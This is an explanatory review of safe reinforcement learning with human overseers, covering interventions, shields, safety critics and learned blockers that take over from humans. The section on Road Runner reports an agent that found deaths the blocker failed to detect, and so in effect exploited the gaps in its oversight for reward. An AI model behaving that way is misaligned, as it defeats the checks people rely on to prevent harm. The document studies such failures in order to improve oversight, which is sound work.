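# Human correction of dangerous actions in safe reinforcement learning

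## How a reinforcement learning agent learns, and where a human can step in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Engineers use it for game players, robot arms, drones and driving systems, mostly when they know what counts as success but cannot specify how to achieve it. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, where winning is clearly defined but nobody can write down the right move for every position. The agent therefore learns by trial and error. Errors are harmless in a game, but on a physical machine or around people, an error can injure someone or wreck the equipment well before the agent has learned to avoid it.

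One remedy is to have a person watch the agent while it learns and stop or replace its dangerous actions before they take effect. Here, *overseer* means this person or a program that stands in for them. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez include a mechanism for human intervention in their definition of safe reinforcement learning. They think every real-world system should have one, though they do not think it makes an agent safe by itself. How well the mechanism works depends on what the learning algorithm does with a correction.

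### States, rewards and values

At each time step, the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward r, which is a single number, along with the next state s′. For a drone, the state might include its position, its speed and what lies ahead, and an action might be a change of heading. The record of one step, (s, a, r, s′), is called a transition. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state.

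The agent's goal is to maximise its return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. The discount factor also determines how far ahead the agent looks. At ten steps a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. A crash ten seconds after the action that caused it then has a weight of about 0.006, so it barely counts.

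Three quantities built on the return turn up throughout the field:

- The **value** V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy from there on.
- The **Q-value** Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards.
- The **advantage** A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. If V(s) is 5, braking has a Q-value of 6 and turning has a Q-value of 3, their advantages are +1 and −2.

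The agent does not know any of these numbers and has to estimate them. It could play each episode to the end and average the returns, but this is slow and the averages are noisy. Most algorithms instead correct their estimates after every step, using the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The first two terms add up to the target, a new estimate that includes the reward just received, and the third is the old estimate. The algorithm moves the old estimate a fraction of the way towards the target, and it can do the same with Q-values. Suppose Q(s, a) is 2, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the Q-value of the next state and action is 4. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and the error is 4.6 − 2 = 2.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new Q(s, a) is 2 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 2.26.

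The 4 in that sum was itself an estimate. Training one estimate on another is called bootstrapping. If the 4 is too high, part of that error carries over into the 2.26.

Bootstrapping also spreads the value of a reward back to earlier states. Murphy shows this with a corridor of three cells, where leaving at the bottom earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 1 and every Q-value starts at zero. The Q-value of moving down becomes 1 in the lowest cell after the first episode, 0.9 in the middle cell after the second, and 0.81 in the top cell after the third.

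### Actor and critic

A table of numbers is enough for a corridor. It is no use for camera images or joint angles, where the agent hardly ever meets the same state twice, so neural networks take the table's place. Actor-critic methods train two of them: the actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. In a common version for continuous actions such as steering, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), training goes like this:

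1. The actor takes in the state s and outputs an action. The algorithm adds a little random noise, so that the agent also tries actions near its current choice.
2. The environment returns the reward and the next state, and the algorithm stores the transition.
3. The algorithm draws a batch of stored transitions. For each one it computes the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the actor would now choose in s′, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared gap between Q(s, a) and that target.
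4. It then adjusts the actor. In the words of *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023), the change makes the actor produce actions "with a higher Q-value as judged by the critic".

Suppose the actor turns the drone by 10 degrees in some state, and the critic's estimate is higher for a turn of 12 degrees. Training shifts the actor's output towards 12 degrees, whether or not the drone has ever turned by 12 degrees there. The actor's training relies on the critic's estimates, which are only as good as the data behind them, and this is one reason actor-critic training can become unstable.

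In other actor-critic methods, the critic estimates only V(s). Advantage actor-critic (A2C) uses the temporal-difference error as a rough estimate of the advantage. The algorithm makes an action more probable when the error is positive, meaning the action turned out better than expected, and less probable when the error is negative.

### Whose actions the agent can learn from

On-policy methods, such as A2C, learn from actions chosen by the agent's current policy. Off-policy methods, such as DDPG, can also learn from actions chosen by an older version of the policy, another program, or a human. This difference matters when a human overrules the agent, because the action that reaches the environment is not the one the agent's policy chose.

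Whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy also affects what an agent learns about danger. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) uses a small grid with a goal worth +1 and lava pits worth −200. Under a common exploration rule, the agent takes its highest-rated action 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of four moves at random. In a cell next to lava, it will then step in by accident on at least 2.5 percent of its visits, which lowers its average reward by at least 5 per visit, far more than the goal is worth. SARSA, an on-policy algorithm, computes its target from the action the agent actually takes next, including random moves, so it learns to rate the cell beside the lava as bad, but only after the agent has fallen in. Q-learning, which is off-policy, uses the best available action instead and rates the cell as though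 the agent never moved at random.

Off-policy methods can learn from a transition regardless of who acted, so they can keep old transitions and reuse them. They store these in a replay buffer and draw training batches from it at random. According to Murphy, each transition can then serve many updates, and random batches avoid the strong correlation between neighbouring moments that makes training unsteady. The buffer is also an obvious place to put transitions in which a human was in control.

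Behaviour cloning uses no rewards. It trains a policy by supervised learning, with recorded states as the inputs and the actions somebody took in them as the correct answers. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a quadrotor that learned to follow a forest trail from images taken by cameras on a hiker, labelled with the directions the hiker walked. The method's weakness is that small errors compound. A cloned policy drifts slightly off the demonstrated path, lands in states the demonstrator never visited, and does worse there, which takes it further off. An algorithm called DAgger addresses this by running the learner, collecting the states it reaches, and asking the expert for the right action in each. An overseer who corrects an agent as it acts produces similar data, since the corrections come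 where the agent went wrong.

### Why the agent cannot avoid a harm it has never met

Most of the methods above are model-free, meaning that the agent has no internal model to predict what an action will do. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, such an agent will not avoid a disastrous action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and been penalized for it.

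This follows from the update rule. The agent updates its estimates only from transitions, so an action it has never tried keeps its initial value. Before the first fall in the lava grid, stepping into a pit has the same Q-value, zero, as stepping onto bare floor. At a 2.5 percent chance per visit, random exploration has about a 92 percent chance of causing at least one fall within a hundred visits. A bigger penalty does not prevent the first fall, because the agent learns of the penalty by incurring it. A neural network that has encountered one lava pit may avoid similar ones, but this does not prevent the first fall either.

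Saunders and colleagues consider several ways to give the agent the missing knowledge beforehand and find shortcomings in each. Training in simulation makes disasters harmless, but the tasks where safety matters most involve people, who are hard to simulate accurately. Starting from a cloned human policy is far safer than starting from random behaviour, but any difference between the clone and the human can still produce an unsafe action, and later reinforcement learning can bring dangerous behaviour back. They grant that model-based agents have some advantage, because predicting consequences might let them foresee a disaster. That advantage presumably lasts only as long as the predictions stay accurate in situations the agent has not encountered.

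The remaining option is to block the action from outside the agent. Saunders and colleagues tested this on Atari games and compared it with penalizing agents without blocking them. The unblocked agents never entirely stopped causing the outcomes they were supposed to avoid.

### The loop with an overseer in it

With an overseer present, a step of training runs as follows. The agent observes s and proposes an action a. The overseer sees the state, and in the strictest version the proposed action too, before anything happens. The overseer then sets a gate g to 0 to let the action through, or to 1 to intervene, and in the second case may supply another action, a_H. The environment receives the executed action:

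g·a_H + (1 − g)·a

Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule in this form for teams of drones, with a separate gate for each drone. Since g is either 0 or 1, the formula selects one of the two actions instead of blending them. Blending could be dangerous. If an obstacle is directly ahead and the agent proposes a hard left while the human proposes a hard right, averaging the two actions would steer straight into the obstacle.

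*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which g is a probability between 0 and 1 that depends on the last several states and actions. It sets the chances of the two actions, so on any given step the robot still carries out one or the other rather than a blend. *Q-OIL* also splits the human into two parts, a rule for when to intervene and a policy for what to do then. These can fail separately, since someone may spot every danger in time and still steer badly.

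An overseer can also block an action without offering a better one. In the lava grid, the blocked move never reaches the environment, and the agent learns that it is still in the same cell and has received a reward of −200 or lower. In the notation above, a_H is then "stay put", which is always possible in a grid. A car on a motorway can't stay put, so an overseer who blocks its action must also steer.

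The notation distinguishes the proposed action from the executed one because the algorithm must learn from one or the other. Suppose the agent proposes to step right into lava and the overseer makes it stay. Abel and colleagues attach the bad outcome to the proposed action, "right". The agent then treats the overseer as part of the environment and gets no signal that a human stepped in. This works with on-policy algorithms as well, since the recorded action is the agent's own. The alternative is to record the executed action, "stay", with whatever reward it earned. This accurately records what happened in the environment and suits off-policy learning, but it doesn't lower the value of "right", so the agent may keep proposing it.

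### Where human input enters

Human input can reach the learning process at three main points:

- **The action.** The overseer blocks or replaces the proposed action, which is the only one of the three that can prevent harm on the present step.
- **The reward.** The human adds to or subtracts from the reward, for instance by imposing a penalty whenever the agent is overruled, and so changes what the agent will want to do later.
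- **The training data.** The human's own actions go into the replay buffer, or into a separate store, for the agent to copy or to learn values from.

Abel and colleagues also let a human change the state the agent observes, by simplifying it or by replacing it with a simulated one until the agent seems ready for the real environment.

A single intervention usually acts at more than one of these points. *UniIntervene++ (2026)*, reviewing earlier robot systems, observes that interventions shape where the robot collects data, which corrective actions it carries out, and how the resulting transitions influence learning. The drone method of Arabneydi and colleagues explicitly uses all three. A human may supply the action during exploration, and each transition goes into a human buffer or an AI buffer depending on who acted. The share of each batch that comes from the human buffer sets how much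 advice the agent trains on. The critic's target becomes r + r_H + γQ(s′, a′), where r_H is an extra reward from the human. The actor's training has a weight β that ranges from 0, where the actor only imitates recorded actions, to 1, where it follows the critic alone.

All of this differs from learning from preferences, in which, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a person watches two of the agent's behaviours and picks the better one. The agent has already carried out both, so if one includes a collision, the agent can learn from the choice that collisions are bad, but the person can't prevent that one. Evaluative feedback, where the human signals approval or disapproval of what the agent has just done without showing it anything better, falls in between. It arrives while the agent is still acting and often concerns a single decision, so the agent can learn from it at once. But the disapproved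 action still goes ahead unless the overseer can also block it.

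## Which actions count as dangerous, and how long a human has to stop them

An overseer who can block actions still has to decide which ones to block. Researchers use at least three tests for a dangerous action, and an action can count as dangerous under one test but not another.

### A veto, a cost limit and a point of no return

Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. They deliberately avoid formalising the definition further. It works when nobody can specify in advance which actions are harmful, but it is only as reliable as the overseer's judgement.

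Much of the technical literature uses a cost limit instead. The usual mathematical model of an agent's task, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c and a limit ε. As Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez set it out, the agent looks for the highest return among policies that keep the cost within the limit. If c is 1 on a step with a collision and 0 otherwise, a common form of the limit is:

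E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ ε

E stands for the average over many runs. Other versions limit the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold, or cap the cost at every step. Ignoring the discount, an average limit of 0.1 allows a policy that crashes on one flight in ten, while a per-step cap of zero allows no crashes.

A limit of this kind applies to a whole policy. To judge a single action, *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) estimates the discounted probability of a violation over the next few steps if the agent takes the action and then follows its policy. Whether an action counts as dangerous can therefore depend on how skilled the policy is.

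Under the recoverability test in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022), an action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or to an irrecoverable state, regardless of what the agent is likely to do next. An engineer lists the states that count as violations, such as a collision. A state is irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but every possible sequence of later actions leads to one. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb, which will hit the curb however hard it brakes.

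Suppose a delivery drone can save time by crossing a crowded footpath, but each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that a motor fails and the drone falls on someone. Most overseers would presumably veto the crossing. A cost limit that caps the chance of harm at 1 percent per flight would allow one crossing but not twenty. The recoverability test would allow the crossing, because harm only becomes inevitable when the motor fails. The test can also classify a state as irrecoverable when the overseer sees nothing to veto, for example if the drone is too close to a wall to brake in time and the overseer has misjudged the distance.

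In self-driving trials, people seem to take control even when harm is far from certain. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) describes 69 occasions on which Google's test drivers took control for safety reasons. Google's simulations indicated that 13 of them would otherwise have ended in a collision. The rest involved problems such as misreading traffic lights or failing to yield to pedestrians.

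### Dangerous actions and poor ones

An overseer can tolerate poor performance, such as a car driving too slowly while it learns. The agent learns from the lost reward, so blocking the action would take away useful experience.

People often intervene because a robot is performing poorly, not because it is in danger of causing harm. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) identify safe but unproductive exploration as the main source of human work when robot arms learn with a person's help. Across five tasks, people controlled the robot for 34.3 percent of its steps under a standard training method. Adding a system that predicts failures reduced this to 24.6 percent, and adding one that intervened when progress stalled reduced it to 14.6 percent. People had apparently been correcting lack of progress much of the time, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of how dangerous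 an agent is.

### Harms caused early

Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a change of course just beforehand would avert it, and they chose only such catastrophes for their Atari experiments. To prevent one, the overseer only has to recognise that it is imminent. Losing a point in the game Pong is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. Preventing a harm like this takes enough skill to spot the mistake while it still looks harmless.

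*Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state k-irrecoverable if a violation will follow within k steps whatever the agent does. Thomas and colleagues note that an agent driving a car toward a pedestrian never has to look further ahead than the time the car needs to stop. The limit is less clear for walking robots. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) observe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* that failures typically build up over several steps as the robot enters unfamiliar states. They trained a network to predict whether a four-legged robot would stay upright over an upcoming period, which reduced falls and other catastrophic failures in simulation.

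Early causes also make harm harder to discourage through rewards. Thomas and colleagues work out how large a penalty must be before the best policy always prefers a safe action. If the penalty C applies at every step after a violation, and H is the longest possible delay between the point of no return and the violation, the condition is:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, C must exceed 0.67 if the harm follows within 10 steps. If it can take 100 steps, C must exceed about 168, because discounting shrinks the penalty more the later it comes.

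### How much warning a human needs

Suppose a drone is flying at 10 m/s towards a wall, the overseer takes 1 second to react, and the drone brakes at 5 m/s². It covers 10 m before braking begins and another 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m before it stops, so the overseer needs 20 m of warning. For speed v, reaction time t and braking b, the distance is:

d = vt + v²/(2b)

The table gives this distance for three reaction times. A tenth of a second is plausible for an automatic safeguard.

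| Speed | Reaction 0.1 s | Reaction 1 s | Reaction 2.7 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3 m | 7.5 m | 16 m |
| 10 m/s | 11 m | 20 m | 37 m |
| 20 m/s | 42 m | 60 m | 94 m |
| 30 m/s | 93 m | 120 m | 171 m |

Assuming that a human can intervene within one second is optimistic. Dixit and colleagues found that trained test drivers took control an average of 0.83 seconds after an alert, but that excludes the time needed to perceive a danger. Someone watching a learning agent usually gets no alert and has to notice the problem unaided. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* cites an average of 2.72 seconds for ordinary drivers. The two cars it tested gave about half a second of warning before they left their lane. In the simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), none of the 32 drivers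 stayed in lane when the automation reached its limits in a bend.

Swerving can need less room than braking. Moving sideways by a distance R takes about 2√(R/b) seconds, where b is the sideways acceleration. This term appears in the speed limit derived in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026). Moving 1 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes 0.9 seconds at any forward speed. With a one-second reaction, a drone at 20 m/s needs 38 m of warning to swerve, compared with 60 m to brake. An obstacle moving towards the drone closes that distance faster, and a quadrotor also needs a moment to tilt before it can accelerate sideways.

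The top safe speed therefore depends on how far away the obstacle can be seen. With 10 m of visibility, a drone that relies on a human with a one-second reaction can fly at about 6.2 m/s and still stop in time. With a safeguard that reacts in 0.1 seconds, it can fly at about 9.5 m/s. Above the human limit, the overseer can still intervene early, when harm is only possible, but will then stop many actions that would have turned out fine. Another option is to slow the environment down, as Saunders and colleagues did with their games, though they concede that this rules out tasks that are inherently fast. Without either of these, a machine has to make the last-moment decisions.

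### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each proposed action against a formal model of the environment and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. It needs a list of bad states and a model of how actions lead to them. Human overseers need neither, since they can recognise a danger that nobody listed. A shield checks every action, whereas a human may miss one through inattention, but the shield's guarantee holds only as far as its model is accurate.

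Shields work well when the model is available. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested them in a small grid world with slippery ground beside lava. Shielded agents committed few violations during training. An agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava, so a reasonable reward did not show that an agent was safe.

Shields are harder to design when the outcomes of actions are uncertain. A classical shield blocks any action that has any probability of leading to harm, which may rule out nearly every action. A common alternative blocks an action only if it raises the risk by more than a set factor, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a series of individually acceptable steps can still break the overall limit. The paper also proves that no shield can guarantee such a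 limit without interfering with some policies that respect it. For example, suppose a gust sends a drone into one of two corridors with equal probability, and the limit on crashes is 50 percent. A policy that crashes only in the left corridor respects the limit, as does one that crashes only in the right, but a policy that crashes in both exceeds it. Because the shield observes only the corridor the drone is in, it has to forbid crashing in at least one of them to guarantee the limit, and it then overrules a policy that was within the limit.

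If no model exists, the shield can learn one. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the model during training and, by default, recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The model is presumably least accurate in the early episodes, when the agent is most likely to do harm.

### Safety critics

A safety critic is a neural network that estimates the risk of an action from examples. It resembles the critic in actor-critic training, with violations in place of rewards:

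Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·Q_risk(s′, a′)

The right-hand side is an average over what may happen next. If the action causes a violation, c and the risk are both 1. Otherwise, the risk is the discounted risk of the next step. In *Recovery RL* (2020), an action whose estimated risk is too high triggers a separate recovery policy, which steers the agent back to safer states.

The critic needs examples of failure but no formal model, and the recovery policy needs examples of escaping danger. Li and colleagues collected both kinds of examples before training began on a real robot arm. Failures that required a person to step in then fell by 73.1 percent.

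A learned critic can also give high-confidence but wrong estimates in situations that its examples did not cover. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) therefore uses a critic that also estimates how much evidence supports each risk estimate, and it hands control to the recovery policy if the risk is high or the evidence is thin. In the experiments, a robot arm learned to insert a USB connector in three-hour sessions. It averaged 56 unsafe events per session with no safeguard, 35 with an older type of critic and 15 with the new one. The average was 32 when the new critic used only its risk estimate, so most of the improvement came from handing over control when evidence was thin. The critic caught 82 percent of failing runs in familiar conditions, but only 57 percent when there were distracting objects or a different cable layout. Shithil and Liu do not guarantee zero violations.

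Detecting danger doesn't help if the recovery policy can't deal with it. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), the recovery policy for a simulated four-legged robot succeeded only 70 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 97 to 100 percent for two other robots. Two existing recovery methods and ordinary reinforcement learning failed on the four-legged robot, with between 38,000 and 55,000 falls.

### Combining people and automatic safeguards

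These safeguards already include a good deal of human correction. For the USB task, people steered the arm out of near-failures 200 times, and the recovery policy learned from those recordings. The critic determined when to use that policy. Similarly, a blocker trained on a human's vetoes automates the decision to intervene.

A safeguard can also check the human's actions. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 83 people in a racing simulator. A simple filter waits until the car is about to leave the set of states from which it can stay safe, then takes over completely. The paper's filter acts earlier and changes the driver's input as little as it can. Driving was safer with this filter than with no assistance, and drivers found it more comfortable than the simple filter. The same check could apply to an overseer's replacement action, which may also be wrong.

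### An action that is safe only if the human is paying attention

Suppose the drone is 25 m from the wall and flying toward it at 10 m/s. It has not learned to brake, and its proposed action is to keep going. An attentive overseer can wait half a second before having to react. Is the action dangerous?

The veto test gives no useful answer because an overseer who plans to brake in a moment and one who is looking at a phone both let the action through. Under the recoverability test, the drone is safe until it is 10 m from the wall, since full braking would still stop it. But that test only requires that a saving action exist, and here the drone won't brake unless the overseer intervenes. Between 20 m and 10 m, the drone counts as recoverable, yet a human who has not started to react can't save it.

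The cost limit works better, provided the calculation includes how often the overseer misses an approach. The action is within a 1 percent limit if the overseer misses one approach in 1,000, but far over it if the overseer misses one in ten. At that miss rate, twenty approaches have an 88 percent chance of producing at least one crash.

A similar change can repair the recoverability test. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) counts a state as recoverable only if a particular backup policy will bring the system back with high probability. If the overseer is the backup, that probability depends on the overseer's measured reaction time and miss rate. Assuming perfect attention instead can change whether a state counts as recoverable. Heck and colleagues found that shields that assume the best about later behaviour block only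 a few clearly dangerous actions, while shields that assume the worst are as strict as classical shields.

The miss rate is also unlikely to stay constant. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 people monitored a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. They reacted more slowly the longer they had waited for something to do, and they did not respond at all in about 10 percent of trials. The task was deliberately hard, so that figure may not apply to drones. Dixit and colleagues also found that reaction times on the road rose with the miles driven. As the agent improves and the overseer has less to do, continuing at 25 m may become more dangerous, even though the drone and the wall are the same.

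## Blocking dangerous actions and training a classifier to take over from the human

People become less reliable after hours of watching, and a reinforcement learning agent may need tens of millions of steps to learn a task. Saunders and colleagues therefore had a person oversee only the first few hours of training. They used the person's decisions to train a blocker, a classifier that predicts whether the person would have stopped an action. The blocker then oversaw the rest of the training.

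### The human phase

The agents played three Atari games: Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. Losing these games harms no one, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophic. These were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the barriers that shelter the agent in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, where a bird runs from a coyote.

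Two of the researchers served as overseers. They slowed the games down and watched every frame for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty. The software saved each state and proposed action, with a label for whether the overseer had blocked the action.

### Training the blocker and setting its threshold

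The researchers then paused the game and trained the blocker on these labels. The blocker was a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, that took in the screen and the proposed action and produced a score between 0 and 1. The Pong version had only two layers of four image filters each. Once the blocker did well on examples held back from its training, it replaced the human, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

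The blocker stops any action that scores above a threshold someone has chosen. If the threshold is too high, the blocker misses some catastrophic actions, and if it is too low, it raises false alarms, stopping harmless actions, which can keep the agent from learning the task. Suppose every catastrophic action in the test data scores above 0.3, while a few safe ones score as high as 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 stops no safe actions but misses some catastrophic ones, whereas 0.25 catches every catastrophic action but also stops a few safe ones. Saunders and colleagues preferred false alarms to misses, so their method starts with a very low threshold and raises it only until the agent can learn.

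The blocker also needs something to put in place of a blocked action. It could learn to copy the human's substitutes, but that is harder than learning yes or no, so the researchers used a simple rule for each game:

- In Pong, the blocker always substituted "up".
- In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement and removed the shot.
- In Road Runner, the agent took a penalty and had to choose again. The blocker never stopped the action it scored as least dangerous, so the agent always had at least one move left.

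These rules suit games in which danger is easy to escape. The Road Runner rule lets an action through when every option is bad.

### Results in the three games

Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the blocker in place, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fifty-fold, from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. At the lower rate, an agent that plays 16 million frames still dies about 1,600 times.

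The researchers saw no sign that frequent blocking confused the agents, although it could have, since it changes what their actions do. The blocked agents improved faster and scored higher than agents that received penalties without being blocked.

### Why a penalised agent keeps causing catastrophes

For those comparison agents, too, a human blocked every catastrophe at the start of training. After that, the agents could cause catastrophes but received a large penalty for each one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. Even so, the agents kept causing them, at a rate that fell to a low level and stayed there.

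One explanation is chance. The Pong agent used A3C, an actor-critic algorithm closely related to A2C. Its policy gives every action some probability, so the agent occasionally picks a bad one. The other explanation is catastrophic forgetting. An agent that avoids a danger stops collecting examples of it, and training on everything else gradually changes the network until the agent no longer avoids the danger.

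To separate the two, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the Pong agent with a blocker attempted a catastrophe. They compared its normal policy with one that always takes the most probable action, and ran each with learning on and off. The table gives attempts per episode.

| How the agent chose actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
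| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning was followed by a rise in the rate of attempted catastrophic actions. Switching off learning cut attempts to a quarter, even with the randomness left in. Forgetting therefore seems to be the main cause, and randomness seems to account for the rest. Consistent with this, after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. The researchers ran this test only in Pong, so the cause could be different in the other games.

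A blocker therefore has to stay on as long as the agent keeps learning, however well the agent behaves. Another possible remedy is to keep training the agent on examples of danger. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) split the replay buffer into safe and unsafe parts so that rare dangerous transitions wouldn't get lost among the others. Agents with a split buffer and a simple blocker had far fewer catastrophes than agents with neither. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the buffer, but their comparison can't separate its effect from the blocker's.

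### Overseeing an agent without looking inside it

The blocker needs only the state and the proposed action, so it can oversee agents other than the one it was trained on. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues tested it on A3C agents with different network designs, an agent that used the Q-value algorithm Double DQN, and an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe in these tests, and the agents could still master the game.

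Abel and colleagues had already described this idea in general form. They place a program between the agent and the environment and treat both as black boxes, so the same program works with any learning algorithm. In a small environment like the lava grid, the program can keep a table of blocked actions. Once the agent has tried every catastrophic action and the human has blocked each one, the table is complete and the human can leave. A table doesn't work for camera images, so Abel and colleagues proposed using a classifier instead.

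They also worked out how accurate an overseer has to be. Suppose the overseer's estimate of every Q-value is within β of the true value, which assumes the best possible play afterwards. The overseer blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate. This rule never blocks the best action, because errors of up to β in each direction can make it look at most 2β worse than another action. Any other action the rule allows is at most 4β worse than the best one. With β = 1, for example, the best action might be worth 10 and estimated at 9, while another is worth 6 and estimated at 7. The estimates differ by only 2, so the overseer allows both.

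An overseer can therefore be quite inaccurate and still prevent disasters. The agent loses about 200 by falling into the lava, so an overseer whose estimates were off by as much as 49 would block every such step. For smaller mistakes, the guarantee is weaker than Abel and colleagues state. They give the 4β limit for the agent's whole policy, but they compare only single actions in their proof. An agent that makes a 4β mistake at every step could lose up to 4β/(1 − γ), which is 400β when γ is 0.99.

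Their experiments used scripted programs as overseers. In Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, the program blocked any action that would take the paddle over a speed limit. An agent without this protection eventually learned to stay under the limit and nearly caught up, but over 400,000 actions its total return was about five times worse. In a taxi task, the program blocked attempts to drop a passenger anywhere except at the destination. This sped up learning because the agent no longer spent time in situations that could not help it.

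When a method treats the agent as a black box, the agent can't ask the human questions, and the human can't adapt the advice to what the agent already knows.

### How an agent got past its blocker

In Road Runner, learning agents tend to discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where they earn more points than on the harder second level. A blocker that stops all deaths on the first level should prevent this, and an early version did so for a long time. After 16 million frames, however, the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had found a new way to die, in a part of the screen that looked different from the examples in the blocker's training data.

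This required no planning by the agent. Random exploration eventually produced a death that the blocker missed, the death earned points, and training made it more likely. Whenever a catastrophe earns reward, ordinary reinforcement learning in effect searches for the blocker's mistakes. Tests on held-out data are unlikely to reveal these mistakes in advance, because those data come from the same early hours as the training examples.

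Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes looking for wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, corrected them and retrained the blocker. Average deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The corrected data contained no new situations, so labelling errors must have been a large part of the problem. Preventing the remaining deaths may require new examples, and they suggest bringing the human back for further sessions as the agent's behaviour changes.

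### How much human time a blocker needs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human's time with a short formula:

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

Here t_human is the time a person spends on each observation, ρ is the number of observations the person sees for each catastrophic one, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 observations and 120 examples, so the total human time was 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

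That figure holds only while the agent is still bad at avoiding catastrophes. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid them and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the human had overseen an agent this careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break or more than 300 eight-hour working days. The blocker only had to learn to keep the paddle off the bottom of the screen. Even at a tenth of a second per observation, which the researchers treat as the limit for a human, the labelling would take two weeks of continuous work.

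Even a fresh agent can avoid situations that the human needs to label. In Space Invaders, the agent starts at the left of the screen. After a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and never went under the other two, so the human had no examples from there to label. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for those examples would have taken 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right.

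Other games have dangers that an agent reaches only after long training. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges it can fall from, and a person would need at least a year to oversee it for that long. The researchers concluded that their version of the scheme would not scale to such games. They proposed remedies such as calling on the human only when the agent nears danger, making the agent seek out catastrophes early, and giving it a model of its environment.

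### Blockers that look ahead

A program with a learned model can predict an action's outcome and check it before it happens. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, used such a model to make better use of a short period of human supervision. Their agent first chose its moves by simulating many random action sequences and taking the first action of the best one. A human blocked bad moves for up to 1,000 steps, then a blocker trained on those decisions took over. Later the agent switched to ordinary model-free learning, starting from the successful runs.

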